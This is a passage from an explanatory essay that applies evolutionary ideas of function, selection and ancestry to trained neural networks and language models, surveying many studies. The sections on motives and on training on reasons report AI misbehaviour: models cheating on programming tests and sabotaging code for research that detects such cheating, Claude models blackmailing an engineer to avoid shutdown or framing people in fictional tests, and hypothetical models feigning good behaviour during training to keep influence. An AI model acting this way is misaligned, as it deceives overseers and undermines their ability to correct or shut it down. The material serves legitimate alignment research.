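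McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, the first model that OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. Its accuracy on ciphers was far higher, but still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. o1 scored nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. Rare tasks also took o1 more work. For example, it formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost without error, but used many more tokens for second letters. Token counts can therefore reveal differences in difficulty even when scores are perfect. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 used more tokens on programs in an unfamiliar notation,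 but was still less accurate than with the usual notation.

Other tests fit the prediction about probable answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 25.9 on the cipher tests in *CipherBank* (2025), against 9.9 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but failed to encode a message in all five attempts. Encoding produces a string that almost never occurs in text, unlike the English produced by decoding. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models, also trained by reinforcement learning, problems whose premises contradicted known facts. The larger model's accuracy fell from 75 to 41 per cent and the smaller one's from 64 to 36, apparently because both often relied on the known facts instead of the premises.

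*EsoLang-Bench* (March 2026) set five leading models 80 programming problems. The best model solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2 per cent in deliberately odd languages that hardly anybody uses. The best result in these languages was in Befunge-98, which is about a million times rarer in public code than Python and about ten times rarer than Brainfuck, another of these languages, according to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). If rarity explained everything, the models would have done better in Brainfuck. The second paper's title points to metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce or manipulate other programs, as a way round the difficulty.

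Frequency still predicts performance on more ordinary tasks. Across 29 languages, *M-GATE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of recent models' translations and the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. As with the sorting tasks, this could simply be because the models had more practice with the more common languages.

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to the newest systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests that reasoning models still retrieve approximate matches from their training text, and that the steps they write mainly make the right match more likely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that a well-known negative result came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. *Embers of Autoregression*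 predicted only that rare tasks are harder for language models than equally complex common ones, so success on hard problems does not refute it. A model that gets everything right can still use more tokens on the rare tasks, as o1 did, but if that difference disappeared too, the prediction would be wrong for that model.

### A plausible purpose is not evidence

Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper on spandrels mainly attacked a habit of argument. They complained that biologists divide an organism into traits, think of a use for each, and accept the story if it sounds plausible. When a story fails, biologists replace it with one about a different use, and rarely consider that the trait may have no use of its own.

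It is easy to fall into the same habit with trained networks. Training changed every weight to lower a loss or raise a reward, so one can say of any behaviour that it must have helped. McCoy and colleagues cite Gould and Lewontin and concede that teleological explanations can mislead. One of their own results needed an extra assumption to fit their explanation. A shift of 13 is by far the most common shift cipher in the web text they searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. That is reasonable, but it would need checking against the training text, which OpenAI has not published.

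The most direct way to show that a behaviour is a by-product is to train the network again while preventing only that behaviour. If the network learns everything else as well or better, the behaviour was unnecessary for training. The selective neurons that Saphra discussed were unnecessary by this test, since networks did better without them.

The training record can also rule out a function, because no training step can have kept a behaviour for its effects if the behaviour never occurred in training. Probably no step favoured decoding "owl" as "own". Training selected a preference for likely words because it lowered the loss on millions of ordinary sentences, and the decoding error is a by-product of that preference. This explanation could be tested by training a network on text with different word frequencies, which should lead it to make different errors.

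### Selected for one thing, aiming at another

A behaviour can have a selected effect without the system aiming at anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because somebody designed it to but does not search for ways to do so. Similarly, many plants behave in ways that raised their ancestors' fitness without pursuing fitness. A system pursues an outcome only if it chooses or adjusts its actions to bring it about. Whether it does so is a question about mechanism, which an account of selection alone cannot answer.

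Hubinger and co-authors used the term mesa-optimiser for a network that does search for ways to reach a goal, and they distinguished the network's own goal from the objective used in training. Their main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread our ancestors' genes, and it produced people who want food, sex, friends and status. For most of human history these wants led to children. With contraception they often don't, and even people who understand evolution use contraception. Similarly, training a network on an objective might give it a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later.

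Alex Turner and Quintin Pope have both argued against relying on this analogy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner pointed out that a reward is a number that determines how the network's weights change, not something the network receives and enjoys. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may learn to grab litter when it sees some, with no thought of reward. Turner's argument applies equally to the hope that a network will aim at exactly what its developers reward and the fear that it will aim at reward itself.

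Pope objected in 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution selected genes that set up the brain's wiring and its sources of pleasure and pain, but learning during life trained the brain itself. People today like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it, whereas their distant ancestors never had any. On this view, the ancestor and the modern eater resemble two networks trained on different data, rather than one network trained in one environment and then moved to another. The same objection applies to *Embers of Autoregression*, which uses the taste for fatty food as its example of a changed environment.

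Pope's point makes human evolution weaker evidence about how often training will produce unintended goals. It does not show that gaps between what training selected for and what a system pursues are rare, and researchers can look for such gaps in experiments on networks without relying on biology.

### Predicting motives from selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to state what selection implies about an AI's motivations. They treat a network's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. A "motivation" is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. They use the word only to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains a part that looks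 like a motive.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that stands in for human raters. Three very different kinds of motivation would earn the maximum reward. The agent might seek the reward itself, or something causally close to it. It might have a distant goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and behave well in training to keep its influence until it can act on that goal. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to cover everything the reward measures.

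The motive the developers intended may earn less reward than any of these. If some tests contain mistakes, an agent that wants only to write correct programs fails them and misses the reward that an agent that wants to pass tests would earn.

When several motives fit the reward equally well, something else has to decide between them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares training loosely to Bayesian inference. In symbols, the comparison would be

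*P*(motive after training) ∝ *P*(motive before selection) · *F*(motive)

where *F* measures how strongly selection favours the motive. If two motives lead to the same actions throughout training, *F* is the same for both, and their relative chances depend entirely on the first factor. That factor covers everything apart from selection on behaviour. It includes what pretraining left in the network, how simply the network can encode a motive, and how much extra computation the motive needs. A motive that is not the fittest can also survive because training stops early or never tries the actions that would have earned more.

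Under the formula, the inference from "selected for X" to "aims at X" looks weak, because X is only one of the motives with a high *F*. However, a motive that would have lost reward in training becomes less likely. *What goals will AIs have?* lists several hypotheses, one of which is that AI systems acquire goals correlated with reward in training but not elsewhere. This hypothesis describes an ordinary case of two motives with equal *F*.

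A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the model omits an important process, in which an AI system may reason about its own motives and change them. A reader of the original post raised another difficulty, that a system that keeps learning while in use has no single moment at which selection ends. The original post also explains that developers contribute to selection by testing a model in ways that don't feed into its reward, then retraining or discarding it if it fails. An agent that pursues only reward can fail such a test, for instance by behaving badly when developers offer a high reward for doing so.

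### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and co-authors deliberately gave two motives equal fitness. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that pursued the end of the level would earn the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

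Training had rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. Running right earned the same reward, so training did not favour either behaviour over the other. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In the selection model's terms, those levels lowered *F* for running right.

By Shea's standard, the agent fails when it runs past the coin, just as the frog fails when it swallows a pellet. Training had reinforced the running because it led to coins. The behaviour's function therefore differs from what the agent pursues, though this became apparent only when the surroundings changed. The experiment does not establish that the agent represents the end of the level as a goal, since a rule such as "keep moving right unless something is in the way" would produce the same runs.

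### One reward, two descriptions

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to commercial training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that made the testing software record a success. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. When asked to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases.

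The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training. When the instructions included a line saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Training still rewarded the same trick in the same way, but the trick no longer broke the instructions.

A selectionist could answer that training had selected two dispositions, one to cheat when permitted and one to cheat regardless. That seems right, so a description of what training rewarded has to include the context of the action. Even so, the reward for cheating on programming tests did not depend on sabotage. The connection between cheating and sabotage must have come from what the network had already learned, probably from text in which people who cheat at one thing are untrustworthy in others.

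### Training on reasons

If what a network has already learned helps determine how a rewarded behaviour generalises, developers might change that first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this between pretraining and fine-tuning by training models on documents about how they were supposed to behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

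*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's work or framed somebody for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting the temptation in similar scenarios reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

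The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios, using instructions that drew out more discussion of ethics, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the model again resisted but also explained why. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The explanations appeared in the visible reply rather than in hidden reasoning. The new responses also put more emphasis on honesty, openness and deference to people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

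In a much less similar set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. Three million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times the size. The advice format alone was not enough. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate was 19 per cent.

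Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in fine-tuning, not from a reward for blackmail. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when a scenario had the model act through software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about fictional AIs. Two results support this explanation. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. On this explanation, blackmail had no selected effect in fine-tuning and was left over from learning to predict stories.

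Training on scenarios that resembled the test improved the test score without a matching improvement on a broader set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on those scenarios.

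## Ancestry: how models and designs descend from earlier ones

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude's blackmail was left over from stories in its pretraining text, and anyone who fine-tuned the same pretrained weights for another purpose would start with the same tendency. Whether that tendency belongs to development or to ancestry depends on what counts as the individual. For a company that does both the pretraining and the fine-tuning, pretraining is an early part of one model's development, but for someone who downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it, pretraining is part of an ancestor's history.

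Models can inherit both designs and weights from earlier models. People pass on designs through papers, code and habits of work, and they pass on weights by copying them and altering the copy. A network that starts from random weights inherits none from earlier models, though its design can still descend from a long line of earlier ones.

### The descent of designs

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, argue that the structure of today's algorithms cannot by itself explain why deep learning succeeds. They compare this to caffeine, which keeps people awake because it fits adenosine receptors in the brain. Explaining why a plant makes a molecule that fits so well requires looking at its history. Coffee plants evolved caffeine as a defence against insects, which share some of our brain chemistry.

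Kaznatcheev and Kording treat the papers and code published each year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as one generation of a population. Its members vary in traits such as the nonlinear step between layers, for which some networks use a smooth curve called tanh and others use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These traits are heritable because researchers take them from earlier papers. They also survive at different rates, and ReLU spread over the years while tanh declined. An algorithm therefore gets information both from its own training data and from the field's experience of what worked before.

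ReLU may have spread because it works better, or because researchers copied what well-known laboratories used. Copying can make even a useless trait common, much as drift can with a genetic variant. ReLU's differential survival doesn't show which explanation is right, because a count of papers would look the same under either.

Researchers also design their changes, whereas mutations are random. Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that random mutations do not have random effects on bodies. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a larger body. If the genes fixed the size of the heart separately, the animal would need a second, matching mutation to survive. If the heart grows in response to signals from the body, one mutation is enough. They call this a deconstraint, a change that lets the rest of the system adjust by itself. Blood vessels are a real example. They grow in response to cells that need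 oxygen, so the genes do not have to specify each vessel.

Kaznatcheev and Kording count backpropagation as a major deconstraint in deep learning. It calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers. When an engineer changes the architecture, training finds weights to suit it, so the engineer need not find them by trial and error. Hyperparameter optimisers similarly adjust settings that ordinary training doesn't change, such as the step size and the number of neurons. Researchers once retuned these by hand for each new design, but now a program can search for values that work together. Automated search over designs lets a program choose the architecture too. In 2002, Kording had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and any mismatch between them was likely to make the model fail. Twenty years later, Kaznatcheev wrote only the loss, and software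 derived the gradient.

A researcher adopts such a tool because it makes the next project easier. Kaznatcheev and Kording think deconstraints also helped the whole field innovate faster, but that may be a by-product of researchers adopting them for their own projects.

The main gap they acknowledge is that nobody has identified the unit of inheritance, the counterpart of the gene, which they think is neither simply the code nor the text of a paper. They also don't know whether the evolving population consists of papers or of scientists, who often keep writing papers like their early ones. They measured nothing, and without a unit nobody can count copies and so put a value on *w* in the formula for selection. The gap does not refute the argument, since Darwin didn't know about genes either, but for now the argument describes the field's history without predicting anything. Borrowing is easier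 to document than selection, and the path dependence in Rahwan and colleagues' microprocessor example requires only borrowing.

### Family trees of weights

Descent through weights leaves better records. Developers publish models on the website Hugging Face, and someone who uploads a fine-tuned model can tag it with the name of its parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and used these tags to draw family trees. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised, meaning that their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

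The researchers measured how alike two models are by comparing their metadata, a short record of licence, languages, task and other tags. They treat this record as the model's DNA. The analogy is loose because the record describes the model but contains none of its weights, so two models with identical records may behave quite differently.

Relatives had more similar records than random pairs did, and the similarity generally fell with distance in the tree. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, and random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a trait changes between parent and child with probability *m*. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. Two siblings match if neither has changed, which has the lower probability (1 − *m*)². Now suppose that every change leads to the same new value. Siblings then also match if both have changed:

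*P*(siblings match) = (1 − *m*)² + *m*²

This is greater than 1 − *m* only if *m* is more than a half. So some parts of the record must change in most children, and in the same direction. One part does so by definition, because siblings share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks. The tag may explain some of the result, although comparisons of the models' documentation showed the same general pattern.

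Laufer and colleagues also tracked how single traits changed from parent models to their children. The licence changed in 15 per cent of cases, and tended to go from a restrictive or commercial one, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to a permissive one, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. A child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and more often came from a template. The task changed in 23 per cent of cases, nearly always in one direction along a rough sequence from feature extraction, through translation and text generation, to classification.

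The researchers attribute these drifts to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. In biological terms, though, a consistent change between parent and child is biased mutation, while selection would appear as some models having more children than others. The drift towards English is also a change in the languages developers list, and a model listed as English-only may still answer in French.

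### Inferring descent from what models write

The tags are optional and nobody checks them, and companies that keep their weights secret often disclose less. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) infers relationships between models from their outputs alone, using a method borrowed from population genetics. A gene can have several variants, called alleles, and closely related populations tend to have them in similar proportions. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and each possible continuation of the prompt as an allele.

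The researchers took 128 lines from a collection of mathematical text, and in a second version from programming problems, and cut each line off after 20 to 100 characters. Each model continued every line 32 times. Because models divide words into tokens differently, only the first four characters of a continuation counted. The results give *P*(*a*|*g*), the proportion of times a model continued prompt *g* with *a*. The similarity of two models is

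*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² · Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²)

where each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. *S* is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. The distance between the models is −ln *S*.

Suppose a single prompt has two possible continuations. If one model produces the first continuation 80 per cent of the time and another produces it 60 per cent of the time, *S* is 0.94 and the distance between the models is 0.06. A third model that produces it 10 per cent of the time is at a distance of 1.06 from the first model. The neighbour-joining algorithm turns the table of distances into a tree. It finds two models that are close to each other and far from the rest, joins them at a branching point, treats that point as a single model and repeats.

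Yax and colleagues tested PhyloLM on the Mistral family, whose developers had disclosed how nine models were related. It correctly reconstructed the branching that led to the five latest models when given the mathematical prompts. The programming prompts produced the right branches but the wrong root. Among 111 open and 45 closed models, PhyloLM grouped most families correctly, with clear clusters for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom. But it mixed up OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from different developers. All three were trained on versions of the Common Crawl web archive, so the tree seems to reflect shared data as well as shared weights.

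Neighbour joining also places every model at the tip of a branch. That suits species, whose common ancestors are extinct, but the sample included Mistral 7B along with its descendants. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which is the parent.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction from a trace that fine-tuning leaves. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and its descendants keep some of that rise. A child should therefore do markedly better than its parent on one task and about the same on the others. For a candidate parent *f* and a model *m*, the score is

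*s*(*f* → *m*) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest gains of *m* over *f* on any task, and δ_min is the smallest gain, which is negative if *m* does worse than *f* on some task. A grandparent of *m* scores low because *m* has gained on it in two tasks, and a child of *m* scores low because *m* does worse than it on one. The method then picks the tree with the highest total score.

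This method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models in 25 small family trees that the researchers had created themselves. Guessing would have been right for at most 17 per cent. When the method used similar examples that the models had not trained on, accuracy fell to 56 per cent. It also needs a complete list of tasks and intermediate models, which outsiders will rarely have.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

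In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors reported that a model can inherit a trait from another model by training on seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now says "cat" more often than it did before. Cloud and co-authors found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, and largely failed when they did not.

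They also had a theoretical explanation, which is short in a simplified case. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size as before. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

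Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the inputs are about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, and the student may also pick up the liking for cats. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, and it fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same weight has a different function in that student.

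A shared start helped greatly but was not required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. As controls, they trained students on numbers from teachers without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise in preference among them |
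|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance. Results for larger models vary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on another Qwen model's numbers named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a Llama model trained on a Qwen model's numbers did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Abilities can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers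 improved letter counting by about 17 percentage points in a student from the same base model, but did not improve it in a student from a different base model.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It largely disappeared when the student's instructions in the test differed from those in its training. They also found it only with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and only for some sizes of that addition. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights, so the effect can occur without LoRA. They also found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers can transmit part of the effect. In Pythia, random numbers drawn with those frequencies preserved 40 to 92 per cent of it.

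### Where the tree breaks down

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's trained weights, so models routinely inherit characteristics, including faults, that their parents acquired in training. Mayr found such inheritance unthinkable in organisms. Ogawa and colleagues cite work in which prompts designed to break through a pretrained model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models did. Inheriting acquired characteristics changes which traits models pass on, but their lineages could still form a tree.

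Merging does not fit a tree, because it gives a model two or more parents. In the simplest kind, a developer averages the weights of two models with the same architecture:

*w*(merged) = λ*w*(A) + (1 − λ)*w*(B)

with λ between 0 and 1. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction. They left merges out of their analysis of relatives in order to have trees to work with, and found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent. If merging becomes popular, they expect that nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network. Some ancestry can still be recovered from a merged model, and *modelDNA* (2026) presents a method that uses samples of its weights to work out the parents.

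In distillation, a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student can start from fresh weights and have a different architecture, so it may inherit the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights, much as a young sparrow can copy the song of an unrelated adult. Often the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than finished text. When Tang and colleagues distilled models this way, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the training text mentioned no bears. Much of the signal was in the probabilities for animal names, since transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left those names out of the comparison.

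Shared training data connects lineages even when no weights or outputs have passed between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were later known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, even though three companies had built them separately. The study suggests overlapping web text, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as possible causes.

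### Shared ancestry or convergence

Vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a parallel in how language models represent numbers. As one counts from 0 to 999, a model's initial activations for each number rise and fall with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers found these periods in transformers, Mamba, LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network), and even word embeddings that predate the transformer.

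The periods come from the training text, where number frequencies have the same periods, presumably because people favour round numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, the trained models still showed the periods. The likeness between the models was also partly superficial. A simple classifier could usually identify a number's last digit from a transformer's representation, but it did no better than chance with an LSTM trained on the same text.

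Whether this is convergence depends on which line of descent one traces. The networks share no weights, so the trait arose independently in that line. But they learned from the same text, which is both part of a model's environment and something developers hand down to later models. "Shared ancestry" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies weights, data or design.

For weights, the most reliable evidence of descent comes from details that don't affect what the model does. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task and still end up with quite different weights, so a close match suggests copying. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply together the weight matrices within each layer, remove a pattern that training produces in any network of this type, and score how closely the results match. In tests on small networks, the score separated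 every descendant, including pruned and quantised ones, from models that had started independently. It correctly treated distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, however well they imitated them. The score cannot show which of two related models came first.

A model's outputs are weaker evidence of its ancestry. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) found that outputs become less similar to an ancestor's with each generation, though over two generations they remained distinguishable from those of unrelated models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that two medical models may also answer so similarly that a test wrongly identifies one as derived from the other.

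Shared mistakes do not settle whether two models are related by descent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different companies and architectures. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Agreement that high is a good reason to look for a connection, but ordinary agreement between two strong models is not.

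Unlike biologists, AI researchers can often test the ancestors of what they study. If two fine-tuned models share a habit, researchers can check whether their common parent has it too. If it does, the models probably inherited the habit, and if not, they acquired it separately, perhaps from similar fine-tuning data. When no parent is available, researchers can train new networks from several random starts to see whether the habit appears without inherited weights.

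### Counting relatives as independent evidence

In 1889, Francis Galton objected that societies with similar customs may have inherited them from a common source or borrowed them from each other, and so do not count as separate cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces how biologists and linguists came to face the same problem. AI researchers also face it whenever they test a claim on many models from a few families.

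A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the damage. If *n* models come in families of *k*, and members of a family have a correlation of ρ on the trait in question, the sample is worth about

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 100 models in five families of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, that is about six. Thakur and Khoury make the same point about their own tests, where what matters is the number of independent roots and not the number of pairs compared.

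The simplest remedy is to check whether a result holds within families and carries over between them. Yax and colleagues used PhyloLM's distances to predict benchmark scores, leaving one whole family out of the fitting each time. The predictions still had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) calculates its correlations separately for each family and controls for model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. Linguists go further, because some members of a family are more closely related than others. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes methods that use the whole family tree.

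Similarity scores between trained models also need a baseline from untrained ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), networks with random weights scored 0.86 on a common measure of similarity between internal representations, while trained networks scored only 0.61. Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute to training a similarity that was already present because the networks shared an architecture.

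When one model grades another, their relatedness can distort the measurement. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given. They found the effect was strongest for models related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour student models trained on text from a related model. The bias averaged 23.6 per cent when the judge had written the text, 8.9 per cent when a model from the same series had, and 2.8 per cent when a model from a different series in the same family had.

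Because models can be merged, distilled from one another and trained on the same data, a single family tree cannot correct for their shared ancestry. A sound comparison would account for shared weights, shared data and shared design separately. Kim and colleagues do part of this by estimating the effects of company, architecture, size and accuracy side by side, but developers seldom disclose enough about their training text for anyone to include shared data.

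## Whether training by gradient descent resembles development or natural selection

Researchers disagree about whether training by gradient descent corresponds to an animal's development or to the evolution of its species. If it corresponds to development, a series of checkpoints helps answer Tinbergen's question about how one individual acquired a behaviour. If it corresponds to natural selection, the same checkpoints would show how the behaviour evolved and might help explain its function.

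### The disagreement

Kaznatcheev and Kording class training as development, which they define as everything that happens between the written description of an algorithm and the finished model, including writing the code, compiling it and training the network. They treat the weights as the network's body, which backpropagation adjusts much as blood vessels grow in response to the tissue around them. The classification follows largely from their definition, because they study how designs pass from one year's papers to the next, and on that scale anything that happens inside a single model is development.

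*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares training with evolution instead. Networks need enormous numbers of labelled examples. One network that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million, and a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to match that. Animals need far fewer. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug.

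Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from evolution, which has stored it in the genome as rules for wiring the brain. A network that starts from random weights has no such inheritance, so its training has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate, or as inaccurate, a name for training on labelled examples as the usual "supervised learning".

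Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein made a related comparison in 2020. They argued that a network adjusts a huge number of parameters until they match the data, rather than discovering simple rules, and called this direct fit. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies the idea to vision and holds that the fitting mirrors natural selection, which also adapts organisms to their surroundings through many repeated steps.

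In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He was comparing results, because pretraining gives a model built-in knowledge and abilities that reinforcement learning can start from, much as evolution lets a newborn zebra run after its mother within minutes. He also said that "we're not doing training by evolution", since the procedures are different. Developers train models to imitate what people have written on the internet.

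Patel objected that DNA is far too small to hold a brain's connections, so evolution must pass on a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for general skills such as in-context learning, and he would like to keep the circuits and remove many of the facts.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks pretraining resembles nothing that animals do. A squirrel learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, without ever being shown the correct action, whereas pretraining gives a language model the correct next word after every prediction. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", Sutton said in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025.

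Sutton's claim is too strong for songbirds. A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song and later corrects its own by comparing the two, which is fairly close to training on a correct answer. But the sparrow produces its own attempts and has to hear them, and it learns only song this way.

These writers compare different things, so training could resemble evolution in one respect and development in another. Kaznatcheev and Kording focus on when training happens in the making of a model. Zador asks how much of an animal's ability comes from its ancestors, Karpathy asks what a model can do once pretraining ends, and Sutton asks what kind of feedback the learner gets.

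### The Price equation

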